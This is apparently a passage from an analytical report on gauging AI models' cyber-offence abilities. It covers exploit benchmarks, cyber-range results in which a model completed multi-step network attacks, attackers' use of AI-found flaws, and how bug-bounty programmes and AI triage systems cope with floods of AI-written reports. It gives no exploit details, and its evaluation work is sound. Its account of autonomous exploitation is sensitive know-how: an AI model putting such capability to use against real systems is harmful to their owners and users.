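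Some of the benchmark's flaws probably can't be used to run code of an attacker's choice. The benchmark's creators told Epoch AI that perhaps 60 to 70 per cent of them can, with the defences off. At the midpoint of that estimate, Mythos Preview exploited about 27 per cent of the feasible flaws, compared with 17 per cent of all the flaws. Somebody had found every one of these flaws worth repairing, yet around a third may not be exploitable in this way even without defences, so the same may be true of other accepted bugs.

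Epoch AI combined about 15 cyber benchmarks, most of which test exploitation, and found Mythos Preview around seven months ahead of the previous trend, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of three to 13 months. Epoch is less sure that the model was a large advance at finding flaws. Companies that used it reported many more flaws, but they also spent much more on searching, and earlier models were already good at finding them. In curl, a heavily examined program, Mythos Preview found one low-severity vulnerability and raised four false alarms. A rise in accepted bugs could therefore come from a better model or a bigger search budget, and counting them would have missed the clearer improvement in exploitation.

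Mythos Preview is no longer Anthropic's strongest model. Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that the new model does substantially better than Claude Opus 5 on the Firefox test, ExploitBench and ExploitGym. The failures of earlier models are therefore weak evidence of what current models can do.

Carlini and colleagues say their exploits for newly found flaws worked on systems with every defence on, including every major web browser. This evidence is the most important and the hardest to check. Maintainers had fixed fewer than 1 per cent of the flaws by April, so Anthropic withheld most of the details. It published cryptographic fingerprints of some of the withheld documents so that it can later prove it had them. The FreeBSD exploit is public, and the researchers say nobody helped the model after the initial request.

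For the browsers, the model found the flaws and built the first stage of the exploits alone, but researchers then worked with it to make the exploits more severe. One result was a web page that could give an attacker control of a visitor's operating system. That exploit is far more damaging than any in the Firefox test, but it is not an example of autonomous exploitation.

### Do attackers use the flaws that AI finds?

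Another approach is to count how many AI-found flaws attackers have used. VulnCheck, which sells data about vulnerabilities and their exploitation, keeps a catalogue of flaws with evidence of real attacks. In *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, Garrity (2026) compared this catalogue with a list of 1,061 vulnerabilities found with AI assistance. He built the list from a Berkeley tracking project and his own record of Anthropic's disclosures. Attackers had used 14 of the 1,061, or 1.3 per cent.

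Garrity compares this 1.3 per cent with a general rate of 1.4 per cent and concludes that AI-found flaws are not inherently more likely to attract attackers. The comparison is rough because the two rates are calculated differently. The 1.3 per cent is the share of a particular group of flaws that attackers had used so far. For the general rate, he divides the number of flaws added to the catalogue in the first half of 2026 by the number of CVEs published in those months, but many of the added flaws were older. The 1.3 per cent is also based on only 14 cases, so chance could have moved it a good deal in either direction.

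The count includes only flaws that attackers are known to have used, so it can miss others that they could have used. If attackers have used a flaw, it was certainly exploitable. But a flaw may go unused because it is impossible to exploit, its owners repaired it in time, few people run the program, or attackers have an easier way in. Some attacks also go unnoticed. A low rate could therefore mean that the flaws were harmless, or that defenders used AI to find dangerous flaws and fixed them quickly.

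A third of the 495 flaws that VulnCheck added in those six months were in content management systems, the software behind many websites, and most of those were in WordPress add-ons. Attackers can easily reach such software over the internet, which presumably matters more to them than who found the flaw.

Many of the AI-found flaws were also still new when Garrity counted, so attacks on them may not have appeared yet. For flaws added in the first half of 2026, the median delay between a CVE's publication and evidence of an attack was 80 days, and Garrity notes that exploitation often comes months or years after disclosure.

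He also looked at Anthropic's project to secure important software with Mythos Preview. Anthropic had claimed 23,019 findings, but Garrity could trace only 126 published CVEs to them, and attackers had exploited one of those. He criticises the company for not updating its public record of disclosures even though more than 150 findings had passed their deadline. The criticism is fair, but the CVE count may understate the number of bugs, because one CVE can cover many. Mozilla groups the bugs it finds internally, and three CVE entries for Firefox 150 cover 316 bugs, apparently including the 271 that Mythos Preview found. The exploitation rate per CVE could therefore be very different from the rate per bug.

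Garrity calls the effect of AI discovery so far "real but modest" and the claims about it overhyped. His data support "real but modest" as a description of known attacks, but they can't show how dangerous the flaws or the models are. The 14 attacks also aren't evidence that AI is being used to write exploits, because the attackers may have written them by hand.

### Contests that require an exploit

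Some outside tests require more than a crash. In the 2016 final of DARPA's Cyber Grand Challenge, automated systems attacked one another's programs and defended their own. A system had to prove that it could take a specified degree of control over a program or read secret data from its memory. The organisers' software checked each proof, so every accepted one was a small working exploit at rung 4. However, the programs were written for the contest and ran on a simplified operating system.

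The ranking was much weaker evidence of exploitation than the individual proofs, since an entry that did nothing would reportedly have finished third. Besides exploits, a system's score depended on keeping its own programs running and safe from rivals, and installing a repaired program took that program out of service for a while.

Two current tests use real software. At Pwn2Own, a contest series run by the Zero Day Initiative, entrants attack up-to-date products such as browsers and phones in front of judges, with a time limit and only a few attempts. They must have found the flaws themselves, and they earn less if the product's maker already knew of one. Google's kernelCTF pays people who break into Linux machines that Google has set up and, as proof, retrieve a flag that an ordinary user can't read.

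Acceptance in either test would be much stronger evidence than a triaged report or a maintainer's fix. The target's defences are on, the judge checks a working attack, and Pwn2Own's attempt limit also rewards reliability. Neither test reaches rung 5, because nobody is monitoring the machine for intruders or trying to remove them. Both also accept exploits written by people, so a prize alone would not show that an AI worked autonomously.

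### Attacks on whole networks

A real attack usually continues after the first exploit. The UK's AI Security Institute tests the later stages on ranges, which are simulated networks with several machines and a chain of weaknesses. It places an AI agent on the network with a goal, and the agent has to find the route. One range simulates a 32-step attack on a company. In April 2026, the institute reported that Mythos Preview had completed all 32 steps in three of ten attempts.

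Epoch AI reports the same score for Mythos Preview, three out of ten, on a different range called Cooling Tower, which no other model had completed by June. It also warns that some tests used an early version of Mythos Preview and others used the stronger version that Anthropic gave its partners in April, so results under the same name may not be comparable.

A model can do well on a cyber range by exploiting known problems in the right order, without finding any new vulnerabilities. According to Anthropic's system card, outside partners tested the early version on ranges whose weaknesses included outdated software, faulty settings and reused passwords, which are common in real companies. Neither a bug bounty nor the AI Cyber Challenge measures how well a model exploits such weaknesses in sequence. A system that finds excellent zero-days may still be poor at moving through a network.

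The ranges are also easier to attack than a well-run company's network. The institute's ranges had no penalty for setting off alarms, and Anthropic says the ranges in its system card lacked many of the defensive tools that real networks have. Anthropic concludes that the model could attack small company networks with weak security, little monitoring and slow responses to intrusions. The early version failed on a range simulating industrial equipment, and it found no new way out of a properly configured, fully updated sandbox. Anthropic regards the results as a lower limit on the model's ability, since the model was still improving when it reached the cap on how much text it could process.

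These results fall between rungs 4 and 5, because the agent reached an attacker's goal but nobody was defending the network. In 2026, AI agents also broke into real organisations while being tested, which is evidence of exploitation that no bounty programme or contest had provided.

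## Is acceptance still a good test when AI reports flood the judges?

Acceptance by a careful judge is still good evidence that a flaw is real. But acceptance counts and rates have become harder to interpret because bug bounty platforms now receive more than twice as many reports as they did a year or two ago. Some judges have raised their standards, some have stopped taking reports, and others let AI systems make many of the decisions.

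### How many more reports?

According to HackerOne's update of November 2026, the surge began in February, when more capable AI models came out. The third quarter was the busiest in the platform's history, with 22 per cent more reports than the second. The figures that HackerOne's chief executive, Kara Sprague, gave to Help Net Security cover a longer period and include the growth in valid reports.

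Other platforms have seen much the same. *AI is driving a flood of crypto bug reports* (Ng, 2026) covers Immunefi and HackenProof, which handle reports about cryptocurrency software. *Баги от ума*, a report in the Russian newspaper Kommersant, covers Standoff, which the security company Positive Technologies runs.

| Platform | Period | Growth in reports | Growth in valid reports |
|---|---|---|---|
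| HackerOne | Third quarter of 2026, on a year earlier | 130% | Not given |
| HackerOne | Since January 2025 | 2.8 times as many | 1.9 times as many |
| Immunefi | January to September 2026, on a year earlier | 136% | Not given |
| HackenProof | Third quarter of 2026, monthly average against December 2025 | 2.4 times as many | Not given |
| Standoff | January to September 2026 | 126% more than in all of 2025 | 48% more than in the same months of 2025 |

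All four companies reported these figures themselves. They make money from bug bounties and want customers to believe that their platforms find real flaws and can handle the volume of reports. Splunk, a software company with its own system for sorting reports, cautions that such figures don't prove AI caused every increase.

The share of reports that Standoff accepts has fallen by at least a third, while the number of confirmed critical and high-severity flaws has risen from 792 to 1,334. Standoff accepted 3,200 reports in the first nine months of 2025. It received roughly 8,100 in the whole of that year, so it accepted at least 39 per cent of those that arrived in the first nine months. In a later nine-month period, it accepted 4,700 of 18,400, or about 26 per cent.

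Sprague's figures imply a similar fall on HackerOne, since 1.9 divided by 2.8 is 0.68. In April, HackerOne said that about 25 per cent of findings were confirmed as exploitable and that this rate had held steady despite the surge. Both may be right, because volume kept growing after April. Sprague also says that a growing share of reports is waiting for more information or a final decision, so part of the fall may be due to delayed decisions. HackerOne said in its November update that the balance between useful reports and noise was improving, but gave no figure.

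Epoch AI, a research organisation that doesn't run a bounty platform, counted published flaws instead of reports. It found that 21 organisations published about 1,500 high-severity and critical CVEs in June 2026, more than 3.5 times the previous monthly record, according to The Decoder's *Security vulnerability reports have exploded since AI models started hunting for bugs*. The rise began in April, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, and Epoch attributes the increase to AI discoveries.

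This count avoids the bounty platforms' commercial interest, but it isn't a count of outside acceptances, because no outsider judges a flaw that a company finds, confirms and publishes in its own product. Some of the organisations were using AI to search their own code. TechRadar's *Google benches open source bug bounty program* (2026) reports that Microsoft, which began using Mythos around April, fixed 79 flaws in its March update and 966 in September's.

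### What happened at curl

The best-documented case of a single judge facing a flood of reports is curl, the data-transfer program that also featured in the AI Cyber Challenge. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, publishes his figures and explains his decisions. He has less to gain from the flood than the platforms do, though he asks companies to buy support contracts to help pay for the work.

Curl began paying for reports through HackerOne in 2019, and its programme led to 87 confirmed vulnerabilities and more than $100,000 in rewards. Stenberg writes in *The pressure* (daniel.haxx.se) and earlier posts that more than 15 per cent of reports used to describe real vulnerabilities. In 2025 the rate fell below 5 per cent, largely because of "AI slop", his term for worthless AI-written reports. He ended the rewards on 31 January 2026 to remove the incentive to send such reports.

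Curl also left HackerOne for GitHub's reporting system, and the number of reports dropped sharply. Curl returned to HackerOne a month later, on 1 March, still without rewards. In *curl security moves again* (daniel.haxx.se, 2026), Stenberg complains that, among other things, GitHub gave him no way to publish the reports he had rejected.

The reports then came back in greater numbers, but they were much better. By April, according to *High-Quality Chaos* (daniel.haxx.se, 2026), they were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate, and the confirmed share had recovered to 15 or 16 per cent. Stenberg thinks that almost every report now involves AI. When he asked, people from more than two dozen other open-source projects, including Firefox, the Linux kernel and Wireshark, said they saw the same trend.

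The models improved in the same weeks that the rewards ended, so curl's figures can't show how much each change contributed to the improvement.

Better reports also take longer to deal with. A worthless report can be exhausting to refute, but for a good one the maintainers have to write a patch and an advisory and find out when the flaw first appeared. In May, Stenberg wrote that curl was receiving more than one report a day, four to five times the rate of 2024, and that he was spending almost all his time on them. The project refused all vulnerability reports in July so that its maintainers could rest.

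### Other judges close or narrow the door

In March 2026, Google's reward programme for open-source software complained about reports that contained hallucinated explanations or described bugs with little effect on security. Google first responded by demanding "higher-quality proof", such as a reproduction in its fuzzing service. CSO Online's *Stop using AI to submit bug reports, says Google* (2026) presents this as a ban on AI-generated reports, but the statement it quotes contains no such ban.

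This didn't reduce the load enough. On 1 October Google stopped accepting reports of vulnerabilities in its open-source products. In a statement quoted in ITPro's *This pause is due to a significant rise in automated submissions* (2026), Google blamed automated reports, "the vast majority of which are not valid". It still takes reports about the programme's other subject, attacks on the software supply chain. Google has promised an update in the first quarter of 2027 but has not promised to reopen then.

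Google and Stenberg may be seeing similar reports, even though Google complains about them and Stenberg praises them. Only 15 or 16 per cent of vulnerability reports to curl are confirmed, but many of the others describe real bugs. In 2026, about 43 per cent of curl's vulnerability reports had turned out to be what Stenberg calls "just a bug". A maintainer who wants to improve the code can call such a report high quality, while a bounty programme that pays only for vulnerabilities has to reject it. Google has not published a breakdown that would show whether its reports follow the same pattern.

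Other programmes have also pulled back:

- The Internet Bug Bounty, which had funded curl's rewards, paused new reports in March. SecurityWeek (2026) gives the reason as an influx of AI-assisted research.
- Intel ended cash rewards on the platform Intigriti in September, according to Kommersant.
- Node.js stopped taking HackerOne reports from newcomers with no Signal score. As Node.js' *New HackerOne Signal Requirement for Vulnerability Reports* (2026) explains, they now have to contact the security team through a chat channel.
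- The developers of Firedancer, a program for running the Solana cryptocurrency network, charge for consideration. Since October, a finder who wants a bounty has had to destroy one unit of the currency per report, and doesn't get it back even if the report is a duplicate.

HackerOne itself now requires finders to verify their identity before they report to a paid programme. Unpaid programmes remain open to everyone.

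A closed programme accepts no reports, so an AI system that found ten real flaws in curl in July 2026 would have had none of them accepted that month. A new developer's system may have nothing accepted by Node.js simply because it can't use the form. A lack of acceptances is therefore weaker evidence of failure than it used to be, and only developers who already have a good record can still collect acceptances easily.

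### The same finding can now get a different verdict

Judges under pressure also change what they accept. Curl has gradually raised its requirements for a low-severity vulnerability. In *Scrutinize our assessments* (daniel.haxx.se) and an accompanying post, Stenberg complains that AI models combine curl's options in sequences that nobody is likely to use and report the result as a security problem. He intends to refuse more such reports because the problems don't hurt actual users.

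He can't simply dismiss every minor flaw. The CVE Program lets a finder appeal, and another body may issue a CVE entry if curl refuses. One finder appealed in February over a bug that curl had fixed but did not consider a vulnerability. MITRE asked curl for its reasons three times and sided with curl in June.

In November, OSS Scanner, a free Anthropic service that searches open-source code, sent curl 45 claimed vulnerabilities at once. The maintainers' verdicts, given in *curl on OSS-Scanner* (daniel.haxx.se), show the effect of the higher bar.

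| Verdict | Findings |
|---|---|
| Confirmed vulnerability, all low severity | 5 |
| "Just a bug" | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
| Completely wrong | 1 |

The scanner identified a real problem (rung 1) in 41 of 45 cases, or 91 per cent, but only 11 per cent counted as vulnerabilities (rung 2). Stenberg says the tool far too readily labels bugs as vulnerabilities, but also that curl's requirements had become stricter. Some of the 36 real bugs that didn't count as vulnerabilities might have earned a CVE a year earlier, so an acceptance rate from 2025, such as XBOW's, isn't directly comparable with one from late 2026.

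Even a confirmed flaw may not show up as accepted on a leaderboard. Since 26 October, curl has handled low- and medium-severity flaws in public on GitHub. If someone reports one through HackerOne, curl asks them to resubmit it on GitHub and closes the original as "informative". The finder can receive a CVE and still earn no points. This affects most findings, since over 90 per cent of recent reports to curl clearly fell below high severity.

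Duplicates cause another difficulty, because when several people report the same flaw, a count of new findings measures speed more than skill. If five people run the same model and find the same flaw, one report is accepted and four are marked as duplicates, although the model did equally well each time. HackerOne says duplicates are especially common in open-source programmes, where several people run AI scanners over the same code. One maintainer, in Adventures in Nodeland's *Triaging the AI Horde* (2026), describes sorting 20 to 40 reports a week, almost all of them AI-written, and usually receiving another three to five duplicates.

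When a smaller share of reports is valid, each acceptance is also slightly less trustworthy, for the same reason that XBOW needed validators. Suppose a judge receives 1,000 reports, of which 250 are valid. It accepts all the valid ones and mistakenly accepts 2 per cent of the others, or 15, so about 6 per cent of its acceptances are wrong. Now suppose total reports grow to 2,800 and valid reports to 475, in line with the growth on HackerOne. With the same 2 per cent error rate, the judge mistakenly accepts about 47 reports, and 9 per cent of its acceptances are wrong. If haste raises the error rate to 5 per cent, about 20 per cent of its acceptances are wrong.

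These error rates are hypothetical, because no platform publishes real ones. The known reactions to the flood mostly make judges stricter, which would lead them to accept fewer invalid reports and reject more valid ones.

### When an AI system does the triage

The platforms have responded to AI-written reports by using AI for triage. HackerOne's agents now process nearly half of all reports and close clear cases, such as spam and duplicates, on their own. Ng writes that HackenProof's system triages 70 per cent of submissions without human involvement, and that the company hopes to reach 85 per cent by the end of 2026.

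HackerOne says its agents match or beat its human analysts on these simpler decisions, and that it introduced automatic closing gradually, after the agents had proved more accurate than its existing standard. It doesn't say how often the agents or the analysts are wrong. If a finder comments on an automatically closed report, a person reviews the report and the programme can reopen it, but a mistake that no one challenges stays in the record.

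The software company Elastic published the most detailed measurements in *Agents vs. agents*. Its programme received more than 1,390 reports in the first half of 2026, more than in 2024 and 2025 combined. An engineer needs 30 to 60 minutes to review a typical report, while Elastic's AI system costs about $2 per report. The system reviews each report in several stages, and a second AI reviewer then scores the severity before seeing the first reviewer's answer. The system also tries to reproduce the flaw on a temporary machine when that seems worthwhile.

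Elastic compared the system's recommendations with its engineers' decisions on 764 old reports, and the two matched 85 per cent of the time. This is less impressive than it seems because most reports are bad. If engineers had rejected 70 per cent of the reports, a program that rejected everything would have matched their decisions 70 per cent of the time.

A more useful measure is precision, the share of the system's acceptances that people had also accepted. On a sample of 300 reports, Elastic raised this from 52 to 68 per cent by adjusting the rules. That still means that people had rejected about a third of the reports the system wanted to accept. Elastic tuned the rules on its own past reports, so the system may do worse on new ones, and the company has yet to publish results from live use. (It also sells the software that the system runs on.)

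In more than 30 per cent of analyses, early versions of the AI repeated the report's language without checking it. They were more likely to treat a flaw as critical if the report called it critical. Elastic says human analysts make this mistake too. But it is a particular problem with AI finders, which can produce confident, detailed reports at almost no cost.

An opinion piece from HackerOne's side in Infosecurity Magazine argues that if the same few models both find and check flaws, they may share blind spots, and that a model reviewing its own work tends to confirm its own findings. The piece recommends that the check come from "a different model, a different method or a different mind".

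Elastic's results hint at one shared weakness. Its system had the most trouble with access control flaws, like the one in the clinic's form, and XBOW's validators also handle these badly. A finder and a judge could both misunderstand who is entitled to read a record, and so agree on a wrong answer. This is plausible, but nobody has yet measured how often it happens. One way would be to compare the errors of a finder and a judge built on the same model with those of an unrelated pair.

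How much this damages the test depends on which decisions the AI makes. HackerOne's automatic closures can only reject a report, so their mistakes make a finder look worse than it is. Automatic acceptance would be more serious, because an AI judge could accept a false report if it shared the finder's misunderstanding. Ng does not say whether HackenProof's 70 per cent includes acceptances. Trying to reproduce the flaw helps in either case, because if the program does not misbehave, that is evidence independent of any model's opinion. In Elastic's tests, about half of the attempted reproductions confirmed the finding.

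Elastic keeps a person in charge of every final decision and says it isn't comfortable with AI closing reports on its own. But its system receives only the reports that HackerOne's AI has already passed, so a valid report that HackerOne's AI filters out may never reach Elastic's more careful process.

### Does money still separate good reports from bad?

In an opinion piece, HackerOne argues that acceptance is still a good test. It says researchers earned more than $47 million through its bounty platform in the first half of 2026, over 25 per cent more than a year earlier. According to Sprague, programmes now pay more for critical and novel findings and less for minor ones. Companies would be unlikely to spend more if accepted reports had become worthless.

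HackerOne benefits from this conclusion, but the reasoning, though limited, is sound. A company that pays for a report spends its own money, and a flood of bad reports gives it no reason to pay for them.

The total is still poor evidence about the typical paid report. In April, HackerOne said submissions had grown 76 per cent in a year while the share that were valid held steady, which implies that valid reports also grew by about 76 per cent. If payouts rose by only 26 per cent over the same period, the average payment per valid report fell by more than a quarter. This estimate is rough because the periods don't match exactly and many programmes pay nothing, but it fits Sprague's own prediction that routine medium-severity bugs will earn less.

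Google has made the same shift. SecurityWeek reports that it lowered rewards for individual Chrome bugs but expects to pay more in total than the record $17.1 million it paid in 2025. It still offers up to $250,000 for a full-chain exploit, which gets through all of the browser's defences. A large payment for a demanding result is now better evidence of an AI system's ability than a long list of small payments.

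Companies are also increasingly leaving flaws unrepaired after paying for them. HackerOne (2026) reports that companies resolve critical vulnerabilities 61 per cent faster than two years ago, but that the backlog of valid, unresolved findings has grown by 131 per cent. A low share of resolved reports is therefore an even weaker sign than before that the findings were poor.

Curl, which pays nothing for reports, provides better evidence that a careful judge can still tell findings apart. In September 2026, a researcher at Anthropic used OSS Scanner to find a memory error that could, under rare conditions, let a malicious server run its own code on a machine uploading data to it. The report included a complete reproduction. Curl's security team confirmed the flaw within hours, rated it high-severity and brought the next release forward by two weeks. Two months later, the same team reviewed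 45 claims from the same scanner and confirmed five, all minor.
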